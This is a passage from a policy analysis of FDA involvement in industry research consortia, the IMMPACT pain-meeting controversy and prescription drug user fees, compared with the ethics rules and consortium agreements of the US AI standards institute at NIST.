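The FDA is a full voting member of the Product Quality Research Institute (PQRI), which works on the quality of medicines. PQRI's *Member Organizations* (2024) lists the FDA's drug centre as one of seven members, alongside Health Canada, the publisher of the US Pharmacopeia, and four industry and professional groups. It also names an FDA scientist as the agency's representative. Each member organisation has one vote on the Steering Committee, which makes the scientific decisions, according to PQRI (2025).

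PQRI largely separates funding decisions from scientific ones. It explains that a separate board of directors controls its funds. This lets the FDA vote on which studies are worth doing without deciding who gets paid. But the Steering Committee also recommends to the board how much to spend on research. An FDA representative who votes on such a recommendation comes close to giving an official opinion on the use of a consortium's resources, which the drug centre's manual forbids its liaisons to do. The FDA's one vote in seven is unlikely to cause problems under the Advisory Committee Act, however, because it falls well short of control.

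The FDA has openly founded consortia with Duke University. The FDA's *Memorandum of Understanding with Duke University* (2009) sets up a collaboration called the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium. Duke and the FDA had also founded the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, which tries to improve how researchers design and run trials, and FDA officials have served on its executive committee. Because the university is already a legal body, the FDA can found a partnership there without founding a corporation. This arrangement is more open to challenge under the Advisory Committee Act, since the FDA would find it hard to deny that it helped establish the group. Its best argument would be that the group does research, or that it advises the people who run trials rather than the government.

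The Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a nonprofit whose members include device companies, has gone further by having senior FDA officials on its board of directors. The drug centre's manual doesn't bind staff from the device centre, and the exemption for official service on nonprofit boards removed the main criminal-law obstacle in 2013. But an FDA official who serves as a director still owes the consortium a fiduciary duty, and so has the divided loyalty that the drug centre tries to avoid.

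The FDA supplied the original idea for the Comprehensive *In Vitro* Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), a project on drugs that can trigger a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat called torsades de pointes. Companies had tested for this risk mainly by checking whether a drug blocks one electrical channel in heart cells, called hERG, and whether it lengthens a particular interval on a heart tracing. CiPA set out to combine several laboratory tests with a computer model of the heart cell, then compare the model's predictions with what happens in human heart cells.

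Takei (2015), in *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, traces the project to a proposal by an FDA scientist in 2012. HESI, a nonprofit in Washington, invites proposals once a year from anyone in government, universities or industry. A committee with public and private members picks the most promising, and HESI's wider membership then votes on them. HESI pays for the first year and matches the participants' money, up to a limit, in the second. After that, the participants pay for everything.

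This procedure put a useful distance between the FDA and the project. The agency's scientist had an idea, but a private body with its own selection process decided to adopt it, and HESI's staff managed the work. HESI's board had 16 members from the public sector and 15 from companies. The FDA was still closely involved. It helped organise the July 2013 workshop that led to the project and then became a partner, along with the European, Japanese and Canadian regulators.

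CiPA also departs from the usual practice of submitting a consortium's method to reviewers who had no part in it. The project aimed to revise or replace the international guidelines on testing drugs for this danger, which regulators help to write. Each agency could still keep some separation by assigning the guidelines to staff who did not work on CiPA. But separating advisers from reviewers is harder when their agency proposed the new method and wants to adopt it.

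These examples suggest that the ban on voting is mostly a policy of the FDA's drug centre, which applies it unevenly. In every case, however, a university or nonprofit convenes the consortium and stands between the FDA and the companies, even where the FDA has a vote or a seat on the board. One would expect this if the limits on founding corporations and handling private money were stricter than the limits on taking part in scientific decisions.

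### What the adviser model costs

Because a liaison may give only general advice about evidence, the companies in a consortium often have to guess how large a study needs to be, which a reviewer in the working group could quickly tell them. If they guess too low, they may find out only when the reviewers respond to a formal submission, and a second study could take another year.

The formal review also takes time. The review of the first kidney markers took less than ten months, even though the agencies had never handled such a joint submission, but the review of the liver enzyme took nearly two years. Nobody can promise the companies that the FDA will accept a marker, even if they have spent years working on it with an FDA scientist present.

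Delays can also harm patients. If a better test for kidney damage arrives two years late, trials will rely on creatinine for two more years and may miss injuries that the new test would have caught.

Defenders of the model reply that companies get early contact with regulators and an independent decision at the end. Goldman and colleagues, who ran partnerships of this kind, argue that a neutral body makes it easier to discuss a new method with regulators early. They also report that companies told the FDA they were using the qualified kidney markers extensively, both to assess new drug candidates and to re-examine compounds they had dropped.

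Keeping the final decision separate from the working group makes sense because qualification is valuable largely for persuading people outside the group, such as a company that never joined or a regulator abroad. They would have less reason to trust an approval made by the scientists who designed the test.

Keeping the FDA's decision independent is a weaker argument for keeping its advice vague. Four years before the manual took effect, Goldman and colleagues credited C-Path's progress partly to "iterative feedback" from the FDA. A liaison who is not allowed to comment on the quality of the evidence can give much less of that feedback. The FDA could keep the decision independent and still let a different employee, with no part in the later review, give the group specific written advice. Companies would give this advice more weight, so the agency would need to make clear that the reviewers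 were free to disagree with it.

The companies can also get specific answers from the reviewers, because qualification has three stages and a consortium can enter the first before finishing all its research. The liaison's vagueness therefore does less harm if the reviewers answer promptly. If they do not, a company may reasonably decide to develop its test alone and defend it in its own drug application. Mergers and changing research priorities may explain much of the fall in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium's membership since 2015, but the fall is also consistent with some companies deciding that general advice and an uncertain answer were not worth the membership fee.

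## Does industry money give companies influence over the regulator?

Drug companies' money supports the FDA's work in two ways. The members of a consortium pay its convener, which spends the money on research and on meetings that FDA staff attend. Companies also pay user fees directly to the agency, which cover much of the cost of reviewing their products. Neither payment goes to an official personally, so the conflict-of-interest laws mostly do not apply. The concern is that an agency may become reluctant to disappoint the companies whose money it relies on, even if every employee is honest.

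### When does influence become capture?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A company can gain or lose a lot of money from a rule that costs each consumer very little, so only the companies organise. Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks and on occupational licensing.

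The theory fits drug regulation only partly. The FDA makes companies spend heavily on trials and rejects some of their products, which an industry seems unlikely to want. But a large company can afford those trials more easily than a small one, so strict rules may still protect it from competitors.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too easily, often by pointing to a policy that industry likes. They ask for evidence of three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward what industry wanted, and that industry acted deliberately to cause that shift. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm.

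In the same book, James Kwak described a form of capture in which regulators may adopt an industry's outlook without any bargain, because they identify with its people, respect their standing or know them personally. A consortium could have this effect even if membership were free. Fees make the problem worse if they determine who gets to know the regulators, since a patients' group is unlikely to have $25,000 to spend on a meeting.

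### The pain-research meetings

The best-documented dispute about company money and FDA staff in a research group concerns the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT). Robert Dworkin, a medical professor at the University of Rochester, and Dennis Turk, a professor at the University of Washington, organised the group's private meetings on how to test pain drugs. The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, reporting with MedPage Today, found that the group had met at least once a year since 2002, at expensive hotels. The Washington Post reported in *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* (2013) that FDA officials who regulated painkillers sat on the group's steering committee and wrote papers with company employees.

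Both accounts relied on e-mails that Craig Mayton, an Ohio lawyer, obtained from the University of Washington through a public records request. The Post found that companies paid as much as $25,000 for a meeting, while the Journal Sentinel put the maximum at $35,000 for each representative. *What price influence?* (2013), on the blog PharmaGossip, reprinted a fuller version of the Post's report. That version describes meetings of 30 to 40 people, for which only the companies paid. The attendees included academics, FDA and NIH officials, and often as many as 14 company representatives.

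In July 2003, after a representative of the drug company Eli Lilly objected to a price of $20,000, Dworkin told Turk that companies were getting a great deal for little money. He listed "impact on FDA thinking, exposure to FDA thinking" first, then contact with leading academics and authorship of journal articles.

It is unclear how closely the price followed the cost. When Dworkin told a company representative that ten companies had signed up at $25,000 each, the man asked testily whether a meeting in Washington really cost $250,000. Dworkin later told the Post that costs could reach $150,000, and that the organisers could not set the price accurately because they never knew how many sponsors would come. Each professor received up to $50,000 per meeting, which they said went into university research accounts and paid for assistants, expenses or a small part of their own time.

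While the meetings were still going on, an NIH employee warned the organisers that people might see a "pay to play process" and suggested holding meetings on the NIH campus, open to anyone interested. Dworkin replied that he could hardly imagine an open meeting producing consensus recommendations. This was not a very good answer, since the FDA's official advisory committees regularly agree on advice in public, although company scientists might well have said less in front of an audience. The group did post its presentations online.

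The organisers' main defence was the quality of the work. Dworkin said the group aimed to help everybody run better drug trials, and that he knew of no published criticism of its guidelines. The FDA replied that it was "unaware of any improprieties" and that its staff had gained nothing financially. In a longer statement quoted by CBS News' *Reports*, the agency said its representatives' recent participation had concerned trial design, not any particular product.

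In 2011 IMMPACT became part of ACTTION, a public-private partnership on pain, anaesthesia and addiction research that includes the FDA, the University of Rochester, companies and patient groups. The FDA said it had procedures to avoid conflicts of interest when it chose ACTTION's contractors. The partnership continued after the controversy and still took company money. In *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a paper from a 2020 IMMPACT meeting, Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Bair and colleagues acknowledge unrestricted grants from drug and device companies to ACTTION and warn readers not to infer the FDA's endorsement.

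### Did the meetings change what the FDA accepted?

The FDA answered that the group discussed only trial design, which is the usual defence of precompetitive work. But all the companies made or hoped to make painkillers, so they could share an interest in a design that made painkillers look good.

The most serious accusation concerns a design with the clumsy name of enriched enrolment randomised withdrawal. Kolodny (2020), in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*, describes how it works for opioids:

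1. Every patient takes the opioid for four to six weeks and knows it.
2. The researchers drop the patients who could not tolerate the drug or did not find it helpful.
3. They randomly assign the remaining patients either to stay on the opioid or to switch to a placebo, and then compare the two groups' pain.

Kolodny objects that the trial measures success only among people who have already done well on the drug, so its results do not apply to patients in general. The second objection is that daily opioids cause physical dependence, so patients who switch to the placebo may go into withdrawal. Withdrawal increases their sensitivity to pain, which makes the opioid group look better by comparison. Patients in withdrawal can also often tell that they are on the placebo, so the trial is no longer truly blind.

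Kolodny says the FDA adopted this design because of discussions at the IMMPACT meetings and has relied on it for opioids since approving oxymorphone in 2006. He is an informed critic but not neutral, since he testifies as an expert for states and counties suing opioid makers.

The design has a reasonable scientific basis. Ordinary trials can miss a drug's benefit if it helps only some patients, and a doctor would normally stop a painkiller that was not working. The design tests whether the drug keeps helping the people who would stay on it in practice. According to PharmaGossip's text of the Post report, one of the group's goals was to avoid such "false negatives", trials in which an effective drug appears not to work.

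The evidence on bias is also mixed. In 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Joe Manchin urged the FDA not to use the design to study long-term opioid treatment, arguing that it favours the drug and undercounts its harms (Endpoints News, *Senators call on FDA to not risk biasing study findings*). Their letter (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023) cites a 2011 review by Andrea Furlan and colleagues that compared opioid trials with and without enrichment. The review found that enriched trials underestimated side effects, as the senators argued, but did not appear to exaggerate pain relief.

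By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence is strongest on intent, where it is usually weakest. An organiser wrote that companies were paying partly to affect the FDA's thinking, although these were his words, not the companies'. There is also some evidence that the meetings had an effect. Bob Rappaport, the head of the FDA's painkiller division, acknowledged the group's influence in a 2007 presentation called "The Impact of IMMPACT".

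It is much harder to show that this influence harmed the public. The FDA might have adopted the design anyway because, like the companies, it had difficulty interpreting failed pain trials. But a meeting with as many as 14 company representatives, all worried about missing a drug's benefits, also needed people equally worried about missing its harms, and nobody seems to have been responsible for inviting them.

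Public meetings do not guarantee this either. In 2002 the FDA asked a committee of ten outside experts whether to narrow the approved uses of opioids so that companies could not promote them for common chronic pain. It was a formal advisory committee, and the Advisory Committee Act applied to the meeting. Kolodny reports that eight of the ten experts had financial ties to drug companies, and that the experts advised against the change, as opioid makers would have wanted.

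### What happened after 2013

Several members of Congress demanded investigations. Two days after the newspaper reports, Manchin asked the FDA for a full inquiry and for records of every meeting at which someone had paid more than $1,000 to the agency or the organiser. He also asked for the names of employees who had gone to work for companies that paid to attend meetings with them. Gaffney (2013, *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?*) pointed out that the $1,000 threshold would cover nearly every major industry conference, and that the FDA might not collect such information.

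The dispute then extended to the approval of Zohydro, a pure hydrocodone painkiller. The FDA approved it in October 2013, although the agency's advisory committee had voted 11 to 2 against it. In February 2014, Manchin and Senator David Vitter asked the University of Rochester who had attended the meetings and what they had paid (Gaffney 2014, *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*). The following month, three members of the House asked the health department's inspector general to examine whether industry ties had eased the drug's approval. Zogenix, which made Zohydro, denied attending the meetings (Gaffney 2014, *Legislators Call for Government Investigation Into Industry Influence on FDA Approval*). MedPage Today reported that the drug's original manufacturer had attended.

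According to BioWorld, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg told senators that the committee had voted before the agency tightened the drug's labelling, and that such votes are only advice. The House members asked for a reply by 15 April 2014. The inspector general does not appear to have published any findings, so nobody has officially established whether the payments affected a decision.

The case exposed a gap in the rules. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, told the Post that the agency's own public-private partnerships had to meet strict requirements on openness and funding, but that IMMPACT did not because the FDA had not started it. The limits on company money therefore depended on who had founded the group, even though the same officials attended in the same capacity. The Advisory Committee Act probably would not cover a privately formed group either, unless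 the officials on its steering committee effectively managed it.

The drug centre's manual for liaisons partly closes this gap, because conveners of private consortia must also tie their fees to their costs and must not advertise access. Dworkin's 2003 e-mail seems close to what these rules were meant to prevent. But there is no direct evidence that the controversy led to the manual, which appeared more than three years later.

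The manual's rules would have made the IMMPACT arrangement harder to defend, especially if the fees also paid for the professors' other research, but they would not have prevented it entirely. The manual sets no maximum fee, and a convener can honestly charge $25,000 if its meetings are expensive enough. It also does not require companies to pay into a fund that the convener distributes without knowing who gave what, or require conveners to reserve free places for patients and independent scientists.

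Outsiders might never have learned about the payments if both professors had worked at private universities. Mayton's request succeeded because the University of Washington is a state institution that must release its records. Most nonprofit conveners have no such duty. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, later recommended that the agency be as transparent as possible about its opioid decisions in general.

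### How user fees work

The user fee involves far more money than any consortium, and companies have to pay it. Congress created it in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when drug reviews often took more than two years and companies and patients with AIDS were demanding faster decisions. In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to file an application that included clinical data. Most approved prescription products also carried an annual fee of about $442,000 each.

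Before each five-year renewal of the Act, the FDA negotiates with the drug industry's trade associations over what the agency will do with the money. The resulting performance goals go into a letter to Congress. For standard applications for new active ingredients, the goal is to act on 90% within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing period. The agency meets this goal whether it approves the drug or sends the company a list of deficiencies.

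Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's human drugs programme. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim, 2020) estimated that fees covered an even larger share of reviewers' salaries, about 80% in 2018. Annual fee income rose from an average of $66 million in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017.

The current programme expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA began work on the renewal with a public meeting on 14 July 2025. The transcript, *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), lists two representatives of the regulated industry among the participants. The agency must send its recommendations to Congress by mid-January 2027. If Congress let the programme lapse, the FDA would lose its authority to collect new fees, and eventually the money to pay many of its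 reviewers. Members of Congress therefore have a strong reason to accept whatever the FDA and the companies have agreed.

Patients and consumer groups have a weaker role. The FDA must hold public meetings, consult them while it negotiates and publish minutes of the negotiations, but they are not parties to the deal. *Drug Money*, by the watchdog group POGO, adds that many of the patient groups the FDA consulted took money from drug companies. Groups meant to represent the public to the FDA may therefore depend on the same source of money as the agency.

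The fees have also supported work that consortia rely on. In the letter for 2018–2022, the FDA promised to expand its staff for biomarker qualification, hold a public meeting on it and publish guidance on the evidence required. A consortium pays no fee when it submits a marker, but the companies' user fees helped to pay its reviewers. Industry also had a say in how much of the agency's capacity went to that work rather than to other tasks, such as monitoring drugs already on sale.

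Industry money gives companies influence over the agency's priorities. An agency that can expand only the services its fee-payers are willing to fund will gradually become better at those services than at others, even if each decision is impartial. The small number of approvals suggests that companies did not buy approval of any marker.

### Deadlines and drug safety

The best-known evidence against the fee system concerns its deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn suspected that reviewers approaching a deadline might approve a drug before they had answered every question about it. They compared later safety problems among drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those among drugs it approved at other times.

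| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs run into these problems. The true effect on withdrawals could be anything from slight to enormous.

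In a letter to the journal, FDA staff reported errors in the dataset and said that the association was not statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the pattern held. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

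The later paper makes the result more credible, but the result is still limited evidence of industry influence, for two reasons. First, difficult drugs probably take longer to review, so more of them may reach the deadline, and they might have caused more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. Second, if deadlines do cause mistakes, the reason may be haste rather than a wish to please companies. Congress could set the same deadlines for an agency funded entirely by taxes, and its reviewers would be just as rushed.

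Comparisons of the years before and after 1992 are even harder to interpret. *Making America Healthy Again*, from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, repeats figures that first appeared in The Conversation. Approval times fell from 29 months to 10, and the share of drugs approved on the first attempt rose from 38% to 61%. The share of drugs that later received a black-box warning or left the market rose from 21% to 27%.

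Those figures are consistent with a more lenient agency, but also with better applications, because companies now get more meetings with the FDA before they apply. The rise in warnings could partly reflect more thorough monitoring of drugs after approval. The trend is worrying, but we cannot tell from it how much the fees contributed.

### Later jobs

Companies can also influence regulators by hiring them. Kolodny reports that the two principal FDA reviewers of OxyContin, an opioid that played a major role in the addiction crisis, later worked for its maker, Purdue Pharma. In January 2020 the head of the FDA's painkiller division retired and started a consulting business for drug companies. According to the Post, two of the officials who attended the IMMPACT meetings also became pharmaceutical consultants.

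Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, in *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (2016), traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 (about 58%) were working or consulting for the drug industry. Charles Piller, in *Is FDA's revolving door open too wide?* (2018), found that 11 of 16 medical reviewers who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left the agency worked for or advised companies they had recently regulated.

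Both studies show that the move is common among people who leave, but neither tested whether it affects decisions. A reviewer who hopes for a job at a company might go easy on it, or might be strict, because a company seeking FDA approval for its drugs has good reason to hire someone who can find the flaws in an application. Many of these people may also have little choice, since few other employers need specialists in reviewing cancer drugs.

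Federal law restricts what former employees may do more than whom they may work for. Under section 207 of the criminal code, a former employee who worked substantially on a matter involving specific parties may never represent someone else before the government on that matter. If the matter was only under her responsibility during her last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for a year after they leave. But a former employee can generally advise her new company behind the scenes, as long as she does not reveal confidential information.

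An FDA toxicologist who had advised the kidney consortium could leave for one of its members. She probably could not argue for the consortium's marker before her old colleagues, because the request to accept it has a specific applicant. But she could tell the company what FDA reviewers think of false alarms, drawing on years of conversations with them. She could also lobby on general guidance about kidney tests, unless she had been a senior official.

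A consortium makes this kind of move easier because companies learn at monthly meetings which FDA scientists are knowledgeable and pleasant to work with, and the scientists learn which companies they would like to join. A rule that barred liaisons from working for a member company for a year or two after leaving would reduce the temptation, but it might also deter the specialists the FDA most needs from taking the role. Publishing which former liaisons had joined which companies would have fewer drawbacks and would provide some of the information Manchin asked for in 2013.

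### The case for fees

Defenders of user fees point out that the fees sped up drug reviews, as intended. Darrow and colleagues found that standard reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 life-years, even if the fee programme was blamed for every drug from that period that was later withdrawn for safety reasons.

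These estimates depend on assumptions about how well the new drugs worked. They also count only the harm from drugs that companies withdrew, leaving out the side effects of drugs that perhaps should have been approved for narrower uses. Still, slow reviews clearly harm patients too, and critics of the fees sometimes write as if only approvals could be mistaken.

A company owes the application fee when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot reduce its bill by getting a friendlier reviewer. In this respect, a user fee is much safer than a voluntary payment to a consortium, which a company can stop making when it is disappointed. A single company cannot withhold its user fees to punish the FDA, but the industry as a whole can bargain harder when the fee program is next renewed.

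The argument that fees replaced money Congress did not provide is historically correct, but it is a somewhat awkward defence of the fees. The law allows the FDA to collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding above a minimum level, so they were meant to add to public money. They have since grown to pay for most of the work. Congress could replace them with taxes, but it has renewed the fee programme six times and has never seriously tried to end it.

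Letting companies negotiate the agency's goals is harder to justify than charging them a fee. Banks and airlines also pay for some of the oversight they receive, and it is reasonable for companies that profit from drug approval to bear its cost. But that does not mean they should help choose the agency's goals. Congress could keep the fee and set the goals itself, after hearing from companies and patients on equal terms. The companies would object to paying without any assurance of better service, but taxpayers also pay without that assurance.

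The FDA's need for outside money also affects which consortia it joins. On a page archived in 2012, the FDA told potential partners that it would prefer proposals that served its mission and did not require agency funding. This preference is prudent for an agency with a limited budget, but it favours subjects that others will pay to study. A company is more likely to pay for a test that speeds up its trials than for one that reveals harm from drugs it already sells. An agency can also depend on companies without receiving money from them, as when an AI safety institute needs developers to let it test their models.

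### How would anyone know?

Nobody appears to have tested whether user fees or membership fees change how FDA staff behave in consortia. The studies of deadlines and later jobs concern drug approvals, where researchers can date each decision and follow the drug's safety record. Consortia mostly produce advice, often with no public record of it.

Research on the FDA's advisory committees suggests a way to start answering this question. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen used committee transcripts from 2001 to 2004 to record who took part, what conflicts they disclosed and how they voted. Excluding the votes of members with conflicts would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. The researchers could do this analysis because the law required the committees to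 meet in public and keep records.

A similar study of consortia would need records of who attended, what each company paid and what the FDA's representatives said. Researchers could then ask independent toxicologists to rate the evidence behind each safety test without knowing who had submitted it. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence from company-funded consortia than from groups that relied on public grants, that would suggest influence but not prove it, because company-funded groups may choose easier problems or may have learned more about what the agency wants.

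The five-year renewal cycle allows a cleaner test of whether user fees influence the FDA. Congress sets the renewal dates years in advance, so they don't depend on the quality of any particular marker. If fees make the FDA more accommodating, its staff should be friendlier to industry proposals while the agency is negotiating the next agreement than in the years just after one. Qualification decisions are too rare for this comparison, but liaisons' advice would provide many more observations if it were recorded.

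The most useful evidence would come from the tests themselves. Suppose companies in a consortium proposed a threshold for a kidney marker and the FDA accepted it. As more trials use the marker, researchers could check how many kidney injuries it misses and whether a lower threshold would have caught them without too many false alarms. One poor threshold could be an honest mistake. If company-funded consortia repeatedly chose thresholds that missed injuries, and publicly funded ones did not, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than anything in the IMMPACT e-mails.

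## Which of these rules already bind the US AI institute and its consortium?

Federal ethics law binds the US government's AI testers as well as the FDA's scientists. The FDA's manual for liaisons covers only the agency's drug centre, so it does not bind the AI testers. Whether the Advisory Committee Act applies is harder to determine. The government founded and runs the AI consortium, so the Act may well apply unless the members are there to do research rather than give advice.

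### An agency that approves nothing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and helps industry write technical standards, most of them voluntary. It does not license products. In November 2023 the department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST without an act of Congress. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most of its agreements and reports date from its time as CAISI.

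NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests their systems for capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It enforces no rule against releasing a model that it has not tested or one that did badly in its tests.

A company therefore has less to gain from influencing CAISI than from influencing the FDA, but it could still benefit. Customers and other agencies may rely on CAISI's findings, and a test method that NIST helps to write may become part of an industry standard or a law. A developer would prefer a method that its own models pass.

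CAISI is also supposed to help the industry. Its focus areas, listed in slides from March 2026, include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad (NIST, 2026). Helping an American developer is therefore, to some extent, part of a CAISI employee's job, whereas an FDA reviewer who did a company a favour would be failing at hers. This makes it harder to say when help has become regulatory capture.

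None of this exempts CAISI's staff from the conflict-of-interest laws, which cover executive branch employees whether or not their agency regulates anyone. Suppose CAISI hires an engineer from an AI developer and she still owns shares in it. A test of that developer's new model is a particular matter, and if the result could directly and predictably affect the value of her shares, section 208 makes it a crime for her to take part. Even if she had sold the shares, the impartiality rule would normally bar her from working on her former employer's models for a year unless CAISI authorised it.

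It is less clear how the conflict-of-interest rule applies to consortium work. A general method for testing the most advanced models might count as a particular matter, because the companies that build them are few enough to form an identifiable class. But the method's effect on her shares would probably be too speculative to matter, as with the kidney marker.

The gift rules also apply, because a developer that wants CAISI to test its model is seeking official action. The developer therefore cannot buy the tester dinner unless an exception applies.

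The FDA's ban on owning shares in regulated companies is the FDA's own rule, so it doesn't bind CAISI employees. Unless her own agency forbids it, a CAISI employee may keep shares in a developer as long as she stays out of matters that affect those shares. Because CAISI is a small office that tests the models of a handful of companies, this might soon leave her with little work.

### The 2023 agreement

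NIST (2023) announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in the Federal Register on 2 November and asked organisations to send letters describing what they could contribute. It had received more than 600 letters by the following January, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium opened in February 2024 with over 200 members and later had more than 280. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among them, along with nonprofits and state and local governments.

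Members normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Under the governing statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory may accept money, staff and equipment from an outside partner and may lend its own staff and facilities in return, but it may not pay the partner. NIST put an evaluation copy of the consortium's agreement online. Its main terms are:

- NIST manages the work and has final authority over decisions.
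- Members, including companies, may sit on steering committees.
- Each member pays $1,000 a year.
- Members have 30 days to check a planned publication for their proprietary information.
- Members may not claim that NIST endorses them or their products.
- Tests of specific models that raise national security concerns need a separate agreement.

The steering committees seem to be a standard NIST arrangement, since NIST used the same clause in its agreement for an unrelated consortium. Under that agreement, committee members serve for a year and confer with NIST's manager to help plan the research, and the manager makes the final decisions.

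This reverses the pattern in drug development, as a comparison with C-Path's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium shows.

| | Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | NIST's AI consortium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who formed it | C-Path, a nonprofit | NIST |
| Who runs it | C-Path and the companies | NIST |
| What government staff do | Advise | Manage the research and make the final decisions |
| What companies do | Share data, pay fees and make decisions | Contribute expertise, data or models, pay fees and may help to plan |
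| Who collects the fees | C-Path | NIST |
| What happens to a finished method | The FDA accepts or rejects it | NIST may publish it or pass it to standards bodies, and companies may use it or ignore it |

The FDA's drug centre forbids its liaisons to do most of what NIST's manager does every week. But NIST avoids several problems that the FDA's partners have. Its consortium has no outside convener, so no NIST employee has to sit on a convener's board and owe the convener a fiduciary duty. NIST also did not have to found a corporation, so it avoided the trouble its parent department had over the semiconductor centre.

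Putting the government in charge should also make it harder for companies to steer the work. If eight developers want an undemanding test, NIST's manager can overrule them. But the developers could then contribute less, and NIST needs their models, data and engineers more than their fees. If all 280 members paid the $1,000 annual fee, the total would be about $280,000, less than 3% of CAISI's $10 million budget. NIST (2023) asked members of another of its consortia for $10,000 a year in money or in kind. The $1,000 fee is also a much smaller obstacle for a university or a consumer group than the drug companies' fees for the pain-research meetings would have been.

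### What the CRADA statute adds

Congress anticipated that joint research would create conflicts of interest, but it left each agency to deal with them. An agency that uses CRADAs must review its standards of conduct to make sure they cover the situations likely to arise, including those where present or former employees negotiate research agreements or patent licences with the government. If the agency cannot resolve a conflict under existing law, it must propose a change in the law to Congress.

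This duty requires adequate rules but does not itself forbid employees from doing anything. The statute also doesn't mention the conflict most likely to arise at an AI institute, where an employee helps a company design a test and later uses it on that company's model. The FDA's drug centre at least tells liaisons that they may have to withdraw from a related review.

The confidentiality provisions are much firmer. A laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner under a CRADA. It may also withhold, for up to five years, research results that would have been confidential had they come from the company. During that time, those results can be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

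Developers would be unlikely to share details of unreleased models without this kind of protection, but it also makes the government's work harder for outsiders to check. Someone who asked NIST for e-mails like those about the pain-research meetings could expect to receive the ones about fees and schedules, but might not receive test results that would show whether a method was too lenient.

### The renamed consortium

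On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. NIST told existing members they did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their agreements.

The amendment limits what members may say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, reproduces a short statement that a member may publish. In it, the member says it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science and that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses any product. NIST tells members to make no "further public statements" and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST a draft of any opinion article for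 its press office to clear before publication.

Part of this resembles the FDA's own conditions for conveners. But a ban on claiming endorsement could still let members describe or criticise the consortium's work. Under the rules in the FAQ, if a nonprofit in a working group thought the developers had talked NIST into a weak test, it would need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper. The FDA's manual, by contrast, requires conveners to publish the proceedings of working groups.

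NIST has also stopped promising openness where it used to. Its original pages said the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The current page for applicants, updated on 20 October 2026, omits those words and says that members will receive the complete list of activities. It now describes the aim as measurement science to promote the development of "super intelligence". However, the FAQ describes six task groups in some detail, so the public knows roughly what the consortium is working on.

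A member organisation must also name in its agreement everyone who takes part, even informally. This is a sensible security measure for a group that discusses chemical and biological risks. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, a summary of the May notice, NIST may form separate groups for national security research, with stricter requirements and members it chooses at its sole discretion.

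### Is the consortium an advisory committee?

The consortium easily meets three of the Act's four conditions: it is an organised group, nearly all its members are outside the federal government, and an agency established it. NIST wrote on its original page that it "has created" the consortium. NIST also called for the members, selected them and manages their work, so it cannot argue, as the FDA successfully did in *Food Chemical News*, that an outside body formed the group.

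The remaining condition is purpose, so the question is whether NIST set the group up to get advice.

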